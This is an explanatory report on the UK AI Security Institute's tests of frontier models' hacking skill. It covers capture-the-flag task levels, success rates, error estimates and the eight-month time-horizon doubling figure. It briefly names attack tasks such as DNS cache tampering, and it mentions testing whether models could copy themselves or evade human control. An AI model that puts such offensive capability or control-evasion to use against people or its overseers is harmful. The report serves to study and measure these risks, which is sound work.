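# The UK AI Security Institute's findings on how fast AI models are improving at hacking tasks

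## The institute, its report and the three claims

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger national security or public safety, including hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report), published on 18 December 2025 and based on two years of tests, was the first public account of how models' hacking skill had grown over time. Three of its findings concern hacking. First, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks AISI sets at the level of a junior security professional, up from about a tenth of the time some two years earlier. Second, a model had for the first time completed tasks set at the level of a veteran. Third, the length of task that models could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months.

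These figures describe test scores. How much they show about break-ins at real companies is harder to judge and depends on who ran the tests, on which models, and under what conditions.

### The institute and its access to models

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and testing began the same month. The institute took its present name in February 2025. Its director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name reflects a more focused remit. By early February 2024, AISI had started testing models before their release. Late that year it published two pre-release evaluations run jointly with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up similar bodies,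 often with British help.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out the arrangement's weakness, which is that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and so relies on goodwill. Some companies have put their cooperation in writing. Beaumont lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit each company to work with the institute.

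Developers normally give AISI access to a model through an API, a connection that lets the institute's software send text to the model and get text back. The model stays on the developer's machines. AISI connects to a particular checkpoint, or saved version of the model, sometimes before its public release or with different safeguards from the public version. Safeguards affect the results of a hacking test because a model that refuses a task scores nothing on it, even if it is able to do it. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model by giving it extra training on hacking, which an attacker could do with a downloadable model.

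In 2026 companies' willingness to give AISI access to their models began to look less certain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote on 25 September that both companies were reportedly not going to let AISI test their newest models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British policy. AISI still had some access, however. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with results for two new OpenAI models that it had tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's trend lines can only include models it has tested, so a refusal by a leading company could leave a gap where the trend matters most.

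### What the Trends Report covers

AISI explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. The Trends Report was a first public summary. It is based on research into more than 30 advanced models and focuses on those released between 2022 and October 2025. Hacking takes up about four of the PDF's 51 pages. The rest cover chemistry and biology, whether models could copy themselves or evade human control, how easily testers can get round safeguards, persuasion and emotional dependence, and freely available models.

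AISI does not name the models behind its own test results. It plots each model as an unlabelled point against its release date and says it does not intend to compare particular models or developers. It also withholds details of its high-risk tasks to avoid helping anyone misuse them. Both choices are easy to defend, but they prevent outsiders from looking up which model scored 50% or rerunning the tasks to check the score. AISI's later posts on hacking do name models, which makes the 2026 results much easier to check against other evidence.

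### The terms behind the figures

The models are large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code, in response to text. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are also the usual measure of how much work a model has done, and testers cap the number it may use per attempt.

Some AI models are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to work through a problem step by step in writing before answering. This helps the models keep track of a long task and break it into parts. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates the arrival of reasoning models to late 2024.

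A language model produces only text, so it cannot hack anything without a scaffold. The scaffold is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. A hacking score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score higher or lower with a different scaffold.

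All three of AISI's claims rest on capture-the-flag tasks, a format that human hackers have long used for practice and competition. In an invented example, a tester builds a small online bookshop on a single sealed-off machine and hides a line of random characters, the flag, in its database. The solver gets only the shop's address. It tries the search box, sees that some inputs make the page fail, and works out from the failures that the shop passes visitors' text to the database unchecked. It uses that mistake to read a table no visitor should see, and finds the flag there. The task ends when the solver submits the flag and a program confirms that it matches.

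These exercises suit a testing body because they can be marked automatically, without anyone judging the quality of an answer, and a guess will not produce the right string. AISI has a private collection of them, the narrow cyber suite, which covers skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The institute grades them at four levels, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. AISI's term "narrow" is fair, since each exercise tests one or a few skills in a closed setting.

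A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network of many computers. The solver has to carry out a chain of steps across the network, each of which makes the next possible. This is closer to what an intruder does in a company's systems. At the end of 2025, models were still doing poorly on ranges, and none of the three headline figures comes from one.

### The three claims and their wordings

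The Trends Report says in its summary that models "can now complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average", compared with "just over 10%" in early 2024. It later clarifies that the 50% figure applies only to the best models, and a chart label in the PDF dates the figure to the third quarter of 2025.

The sources give slightly different figures for the starting point. The body of the Trends Report gives under 9% in late 2023, as does the UK government's press release for the launch, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's own short summary rounds this to 9%. These figures need not contradict the "just over 10%". The dates differ by a few months, and AISI's charts track the best score any model had reached so far, so one slightly better model around the turn of the year would be enough to raise the line from one value to the other.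 The rise is about fivefold from either baseline.

The definition of "apprentice" matters more, and the report gives two. The page of milestones near the front equates apprentice level with less than one year of experience. The glossary at the back defines it as one to three years of professional work, on top of at least university-level knowledge of security, and its examples include opportunistic criminals and less skilled hackers for hire. The glossary is the better guide because AISI has kept to its definition since. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* again defined apprentice level as roughly one to three years.

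The claim about expert-level tasks concerns a first occurrence, not a rate. AISI writes that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete "any" tasks at this level, which typically require more than ten years of experience. According to its chart label, this happened in the second quarter. That is consistent with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, in which AISI says that no model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. The summary refers to "tasks" but the chart label refers to "an expert-level task", so a single solved exercise may have been enough to pass the milestone. The milestone marks the first score above zero and does not mean that a model worked at the level of an expert with ten years of experience.

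The UK government's press release describes the expert task as "requiring up to 10 years of experience", but AISI says it requires more than ten. On AISI's scale, three to ten years is the practitioner level, one below expert, so the press release, taken literally, describes a lesser achievement than the one AISI announced. This looks like a drafting error.

AISI also estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every eight months. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and looks for the length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. AISI estimates that this length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If the pace held, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year, from one hour to nearly three.

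In the body of the report, AISI calls the eight-month doubling time "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time may well be shorter and progress faster. Unfortunately, the summary and press release omit this qualifier. The appendix gives one reason to think progress was faster. AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoints were better, the early part of the curve is too high, and the rise from there to 2025 looks more gradual than it was.

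### What AISI warned about

AISI wrote that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast". The government repeated this warning in its press release and added that the work was not an assessment of real-world risk either. The warning is awkward because people quote doubling times mostly to extrapolate from them. AISI partly acknowledges this in its short summary, where it says that the trends may not continue but that the possibility that they will has to be taken seriously.

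AISI also cautioned that success in controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions, where cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into a working operation matter. If so, the scores would overstate the practical threat.

Another warning points the opposite way, because AISI acknowledged that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, particularly in the hands of an attacker. Besides not fine-tuning the models, it gave them less computing power than they could have benefited from and did not always build a scaffold to suit the model. When it spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, that model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A 50% score therefore reflects AISI's tools and limits, which a well-funded attacker would not have to accept. The possibility of higher scores does not cancel out the earlier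 warning, which concerns what a high score means outside the test.

Later results have superseded all three figures. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, and AISI put its success rate on expert-level tasks at 73%. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

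## How tasks are graded and how success rates rose

The 50% score from 2025 and the 73% score from April 2026 are both averages over tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. Their meaning depends on who decided that a task was "apprentice" or "expert", and on how AISI combined a few hundred attempts into a single percentage.

### The tasks and their levels

The suite also covers website attacks, reverse engineering, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and breaking cryptography. In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) made a few example tasks public in the report on their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One easy task is to write a web page that makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site. A harder one is to tamper with a DNS cache, the stored list that a network uses to turn website names into numerical addresses. Victims who type a familiar name then reach a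 machine the attacker chose.

Models received very little information, typically just the address where the flag was and a request to find it. They worked on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools.

AISI defines each level by the kind of person who should be able to solve its tasks. The table's last column shows the number of tasks at each level in the set AISI used in July 2026.

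| Level | Who should be able to solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A novice in security with some technical skill, such as a data analyst or engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years of professional security work | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years, or a specialist in one area, such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | A veteran with at least ten years and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

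These 70 tasks are a subset of the full suite, which had 96 by then. AISI uses the smaller set to compare new models with old ones. There are only eight expert tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

AISI's scale goes higher than "expert". In 2024 it ran from zero, meaning no skill, to six, with levels five and six standing for moderately and well-resourced nation states. The suite had no tasks at those two levels. In their report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that automated tests at those levels are inherently hard to build because state hackers are so sophisticated and well funded. Even a score of 100% on the whole suite would therefore not show how a model compares with a state's hacking unit.

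The levels are based on human judgement. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its level, and an AISI researcher then adjusted the levels for consistency. In late 2024 the suite had 47 tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition, so the reviewers could check their ratings against human competitors' results, but they had no such results for the 32 private tasks.

The reviewers also gave each task a separate rating for each skill it needed. One task, which involves breaking out of a restricted part of a computer's file system, got an apprentice rating for exploitation and a non-expert rating for networking. The July 2026 counts add up to 70, so by then each task evidently had a single level.

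Because the tasks are graded this way, a model's score doesn't show how it compares with people. In chemistry and biology, the Trends Report compares models with the measured scores of PhD-level scientists, but its chart of hacking results has no human scores. A model that solves half the apprentice tasks is not necessarily half as good as an apprentice, because real apprentices might average 30% on the same tasks, or 90%. The chart therefore doesn't support the heading AISI gave it in the PDF edition, "AI models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts". US AISI and UK AISI were more careful in 2024, when they warned that there was "no guarantee that these tasks reflect realistic workflows" for the people the levels are named after.

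Models working under the same limits still do worse on tasks with higher ratings, which suggests the reviewers put the tasks in roughly the right order. That order is easier to trust than the number of years attached to each level.

AISI did not publish the exact make-up of the task set behind the 2025 figures, and the suite has changed a good deal. The 47 tasks of late 2024 included 29 at non-expert level, 14 at apprentice level and only two at expert level. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 71 tasks, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* has results for 78. The 70-task set has 11 fewer non-expert tasks than the 2024 suite, so AISI must have dropped some, regraded them or left them out of the subset. The July 2026 counts are therefore only a rough guide to how many tasks were behind the 50% score.

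The advantage of private tasks is that a model is unlikely to have read their solutions during training. In May 2024, models did about as well on AISI's private challenges as on public ones (AISI, 2024), which suggests that leaked solutions were not inflating the scores. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test later that year, models did slightly worse on the private tasks. Leaks could explain the gap, but the two groups of tasks were small and differed in difficulty, so the result is weak evidence either way.

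### From attempts to a percentage

For the Trends Report, AISI normally had each model attempt each task ten times. If three of the ten attempts succeed, the task's success rate is 0.3. The model's score at a level is the plain average of these rates over all the tasks at that level. With *n* tasks and success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

Every task counts equally, however long or important it is.

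AISI then calculates a standard error, which indicates how far the score might be from what the model would average on a very large collection of similar tasks. It takes the standard deviation of the task rates, *s*, which measures how widely they are spread, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

As a rule of thumb, if the tasks are a fair sample of the large collection, the average over that collection lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time.

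To illustrate the size of the error at apprentice level, suppose a hypothetical model attempts 25 apprentice tasks. It solves eight every time, eight never, and nine on half its attempts, so its score is 50%. The standard deviation of its success rates across tasks is about 0.41. Dividing that by √25, or 5, gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side of the score give a range from 34% to 66%.

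Models tend either to solve a hacking task nearly every time or to fail it nearly every time, so 8 points is a realistic standard error for a set of 25. It would be about 3 points if the model had an even chance on every task, because the rates would then differ only through luck. In the o1 test, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. US AISI and UK AISI give o1 an average of 34.5% on it, with a standard error of 7.1 points. That implies that o1's success rates on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 44 points, close to the largest possible for that average.

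An error of that size matters when comparing models that score 45% and 52%, but it is far too small to explain a rise from 9% to 50%.

In a second invented example, a model makes ten attempts at each of eight expert-level tasks and succeeds once in the 80 attempts. Its success rate is 10% on one task and zero on the other seven, so its score is 1.25%. The standard deviation across tasks is about 3.5 percentage points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 1.25 points, as large as the score. AISI could still truthfully report that this model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

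Luck could easily produce such a result. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 80 attempts. Testing many models makes at least one lucky success even more likely.

The standard error doesn't account for how the scores would change with a different scaffold, or for whether the reviewers put tasks at the right level. Mistakes in the test itself can also affect the scores. During the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, an ambiguous prompt led the model to submit some correct flags in the wrong format. Staff had to find these cases by hand and count them as successes.

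The error bars can also make a comparison between two models look less certain than it is, because both models attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. It is better to compare the models task by task and measure how much the differences vary, but AISI's charts show only each model's overall score.

### Scores up to the end of 2025

For each level, the Trends Report's hacking chart has a stepped line showing the highest success rate any model has reached so far, so the line can't fall when weaker models come out. This is a sensible choice for a security body, since a serious attacker would presumably use the best model available. But it makes the line slightly too high, because when several models have similar ability, the one with the luckiest attempts sets the record.

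According to the notes on the chart, the best models were averaging above 20% on non-expert tasks by the end of 2022. On apprentice tasks, the best score was still under 9% in late 2023. In May 2024, AISI reported that publicly available models could solve simple challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. The apprentice score passed 20% in the last quarter of 2024 and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025, so up to 30 points of the 41-point rise came in a year or less.

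The two joint tests from late 2024 give more detail on models from the period when the apprentice score was passing 20%. They use a different measure, pass@10, which is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%). The version from four months earlier had solved four of the apprentice tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved none.

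Pass@10 can be far higher than the average success rate. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@10 was 36%, or five of 14 tasks. Its average success rate could be anywhere from under 4%, if it solved each of those five tasks only once, to 36%, if it solved them on every attempt. Comparing its 36% with the 50% average success rate from 2025 therefore probably understates how much models improved in between.

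The o1 results are harder to interpret because the report gives two different scores for o1. The summary gives it a pass@10 of 46% at apprentice level, equal to the best of the other models, but the results section gives it 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%, on 13 apprentice tasks. A score of 36% is impossible on 13 tasks, since solving four would give 31% and solving five would give 38%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score had also risen from 36% to 46% in about a month, although the model had not changed. With so few tasks, removing one and solving one more is enough to produce a rise of that size.

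On either version of the figures, o1 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at apprentice level, and it did worse on the non-expert tasks, with 79% against 90%. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, and AISI later dated the start of a faster trend to their arrival. But the early version the institutes tested had trouble using its tools, which may have held it back. The large gains at apprentice level came with the 2025 models.

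Human testers also intervened to find out how far the 2024 models were from succeeding. On one apprentice-level task, they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which method of attack to use and gave it an outline of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack. A harder task required exploiting three weaknesses. The model consistently identified two of them, but there was no sign that it could exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with hints. These failures were not near misses, but US AISI and UK AISI chose only a handful of tasks for this exercise, so it cannot show what most failures were like.

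The lack of any expert-level success before April 2025 is weak evidence of a firm barrier, because the suite had only two expert tasks as late as December 2024. AISI added more later, and each new task gave models another chance at a first success. AISI may also have run older models on the newer tasks, which would make the earlier zeros more meaningful. The results of the following year are better evidence that the first success wasn't just luck.

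### Scores in 2026

In March 2026, AISI wrote in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the best models completed expert tasks only "occasionally". A month later, Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them.

AISI gave only the 73% figure in its text and showed the results for the other levels in charts, from which journalists estimated the numbers by eye. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* puts Mythos Preview at roughly 95% on non-expert, 85% on apprentice and 93% on practitioner tasks. UC Today's estimate for apprentice tasks is slightly higher, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

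OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. AISI tested it on a 95-task version of the suite. AISI had built the harder tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.4, released in March, averaged 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%. GPT-5.5 reached 99% on practitioner tasks.

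Mythos Preview's expert score fell from 73% to 68.6% between two sets of results. All four of the later expert scores match five attempts at each of 21 tasks, with 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105. The earlier 73% would be 77 out of 105. If there were 21 expert tasks, the drop would amount to five successes, which chance or a small change to the tasks could easily explain. A set of 21 would also make the 2026 expert scores much more reliable than scores from the eight expert tasks in the 70-task subset.

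GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were already solving about half the expert tasks, so Mythos Preview's result looks less like a sudden leap, though it was still a large improvement. Irregular's own evaluations also showed a large improvement, with success on its hard tasks rising from near zero to roughly 60% even before AISI published its Mythos Preview results. Irregular also helped build AISI's tasks, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

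By July 2026, the companies with the strongest models were no longer the only ones achieving such scores. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February, four months before GLM-5.2. This is one of the cleaner comparisons AISI has published, because every model attempted the same 70 tasks five times with the same token budget. The models also performed about equally when AISI repeated the test with all 96 tasks and a budget twenty times as large.

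Although average success rates have risen, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, according to an AISI analysis that included the narrow cyber suite. A company that relies on a model to find a certain kind of flaw could therefore get worse results after upgrading to a model with a higher overall score.

The suite was also running out of tasks that could challenge the best models. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved all six on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 had done the same on five. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Yet GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. Many of those failures must have been on tasks that take a human less than eight hours, so a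 task's level and its length are different measures of difficulty.

### Which scores can be compared

The table sets out the main results with the way AISI measured each one.

| Date | Model | Level | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best so far | Apprentice | Under 9% | Average of ten attempts |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apprentice | 36% | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
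| Third quarter of 2025 | Best so far | Apprentice | 50% | Average of ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Apprentice | About 85% | Average of five attempts, up to 2.5 million tokens each |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Practitioner | About 93% | Average of five attempts, up to 50 million tokens each |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Expert | 73% | Average of five attempts, up to 50 million tokens each |

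The April 2026 practitioner and expert scores are not comparable with the apprentice score above them, because AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the two upper levels and 2.5 million on the two lower ones. A model with more tokens can keep working on a task it would otherwise have to abandon. This is almost certainly why Mythos Preview appears to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, which are meant to be easier.

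The same problem affects comparisons of expert scores over time. AISI's April chart of expert scores uses a budget of 50 million tokens and begins only in August 2025. Earlier models may have had much smaller budgets when they scored zero. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Some of the rise from zero to 73% could therefore come from the larger budget. However, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview are on the same chart, and their scores of 52.4% and 68.6% still differ by 16 points.

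The apprentice scores are more reliable. AISI's April 2026 chart of the lower levels uses the 2.5-million limit for every model back to November 2022, so the rise on that chart does not come from a growing budget. The number of attempts per task fell from ten for models up to Claude 4 Opus to five for GPT-5 and later models. With five attempts, each task's success rate can only be a multiple of 20%, which makes the score slightly noisier but does not raise or lower it on average. Halving the number of attempts would lower a pass@10 score, because the model would have fewer chances to succeed once.

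McFadyen and colleagues' scores on the same suite are not directly comparable with those in AISI's April charts. The researchers gave models 50 million tokens, told them whether they had completed the task, and used the newer version of Mythos Preview. They were studying how performance grows as a model gets more tokens, which is not what the April charts measure.

Even when two scores come from identical tests, the gap in percentage points can be a poor measure of progress because it doesn't show how long the gain took. The apprentice score rose by 41 points in about 21 months, between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, then by about 35 points in around eight months, up to April 2026.

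Odds, the number of successes for each failure, are a better scale for such comparisons. A 9% success rate means odds of 0.1, 50% means odds of 1, and 85% means odds of 5.7. The odds grew tenfold in the first 21 months and nearly sixfold in the next eight. At the earlier pace, they would have grown about 2.4-fold in eight months.

The distortion is worst near 100%. A rise from 40% to 50% increases a model's odds of success by half. A rise from 85% to 95% is also ten points, but it more than triples the odds, from 5.7 to 19, because the model fails 5 times in 100 instead of 15. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens as it approaches that limit doesn't show that models have stopped improving.

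Odds can also mislead, because a score is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. A model could reach 84% on 25 apprentice tasks by solving 21 of them every time and the other four never, and odds of about 5 would then not describe its chances on any of the tasks. Small errors in the score also become large errors in the odds when the score is near 100%. If a score of 95% has a standard error of 4 points, the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 99. At that point the suite needs harder tasks, and changing the scale can't replace them.

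## How task length is measured and where the eight-month figure comes from

Task length is a more durable scale than the success rate, because testers can keep adding longer tasks until they can no longer build them. AISI estimated how fast that length is growing using a method from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models mainly on software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

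The method gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated chance of success. It has six steps:

1. Give every task a length, the time a human expert needs to complete it.
2. Have a model attempt every task several times, and record each success and failure.
3. Fit a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
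4. Read off the length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. Do the same for each leading model, and plot the horizons against the models' release dates.
6. Fit an exponential curve to those points, and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

### The curve for a single model

Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length, so that each doubling of length takes up the same space. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

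P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, this comes to one half. The number *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. A program tries different values of *h* and *k* to find the curve that best fits the model's recorded successes and failures.

The same formula gives the horizon for any other chance of success. At 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*k* has to equal 0.25, so

80% horizon = *h* × 0.25^(1/*k*)

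A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a *k* of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 64 × 0.25, or 16 minutes. With a *k* of 2, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes, because the curve would stay high for longer and then drop more sharply.

| Task length | Chance of success if *k* = 1 | Chance of success if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | Over 99% |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 94% |
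| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% | 6% |

A *k* of about 1 is realistic, at least for software. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* between about 0.8 and 1.

The smooth curve doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance at a given length mostly means that the model can do about half the tasks of that length.

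Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If length alone determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Length evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model. AISI accepts this, and notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

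### What a one-hour horizon means

A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour. The hour is the human expert's time, and METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that a model can do any job that takes a person an hour. In May 2026 AISI spelled out how to read one of its own results. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's test set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in the narrow cyber suite. (If *k* were 1, its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes, like the invented model's.)

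The condition about resemblance matters because horizons vary widely between kinds of task. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Hacking exercises are also tidier than most work, because the solver knows what counts as success and everything needed is in one place. METR advises thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would be much faster. Solvers of capture-the-flag tasks likewise start with no knowledge of the target.

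A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Trying a million passwords would not count as a long task either, however long it took a person, because each attempt is independent of the others.

People given an hour for a task don't necessarily have a one-hour horizon, so a model with a one-hour horizon isn't necessarily equivalent to a person with an hour to spare. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to their human testers, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, they got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They think this is artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged testers to give up early and move on to something easier. Still, a model with a one-hour horizon may be closer to those testers in ability than readers would expect from the one-hour figure.

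### From horizons to eight months

For two models, the doubling time is

doubling time = months between their releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. A rise from 8 to 64 minutes is three doublings, so if it took 24 months, the doubling time is eight months.

The Trends Report puts task length for hacking at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025, roughly 28 months later. A rise from exactly ten minutes to exactly 60 would be sixfold, or about 2.58 doublings, which is one doubling every 10.8 months. The true start was lower and the true end higher, so these end points only show that the doubling time was under about 11 months. For the end points alone to give eight months, task length would have to grow about elevenfold, for example from six minutes to 68.

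AISI got its figure by fitting a curve to all the leading models, so the models between the first and last also affect the result. Suppose five models came out seven months apart, with horizons of 8, 8, 16, 64 and 64 minutes. The first and last alone give a doubling time of 9.3 months. The best straight line through the logarithms of all five gives 7.8 months, because most of the growth came in the middle. Both are valid ways to summarise an uneven rise.

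Outsiders cannot redo AISI's fit from its chart, because the points are unlabelled and the short times are hard to read. The chart uses a linear scale that runs up to an hour and three quarters, so three minutes and six minutes are at almost the same height. But six minutes is double three, so that difference would affect the fit as much as the difference between 45 and 90 minutes.

A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8 times a year, compared with 2.1 times if it doubles every 11 months and 5.3 times if it doubles every five. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about eight hours at the eight-month rate, four and a half hours at the 11-month rate and 28 hours at the five-month rate.

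Kwa and colleagues point out that an error in the doubling time distorts a forecast more than an error in the horizon does. A one-hour horizon that doubles every eight months reaches eight hours in 24 months. If the horizon is really half an hour, reaching eight hours takes 32 months. If it is one hour but doubles every 16 months, it takes 48 months.

The doubling time is easier to estimate than a single model's horizon, which can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and refitting the curve. Much of this error is common to all the models, since a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every horizon. If the error raises them all by the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't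 change. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time on METR's software tasks was 207 days, or just under seven months, with an interval from 166 to 240 days.

AISI's trend covers less growth and a shorter period than METR's. METR's horizons grew more than 3,000-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. That range was wide enough for Kwa and colleagues to show that an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line. AISI's increase, perhaps ten- or twentyfold, is a weaker test of whether growth is exponential. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model of its data and does not treat it as a fixed law.

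In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months. The two must double at the same rate if *k* in the formula above is the same for every model, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. Their agreement therefore shows that the curve's steepness did not change much as models improved, but it doesn't confirm the eight-month figure.

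METR also notes that better results on very long tasks can lower its own 80% horizons, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If the invented model's chance of success on 256-minute tasks rose from 20% to 33% and its 50% horizon stayed the same, *k* would fall to 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 16 minutes to four, even though it had not become worse at any task. In a real fit the 50% horizon would probably rise as well, so the drop would be smaller.

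Each doubling of task length may not reflect an equal gain in ability either. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

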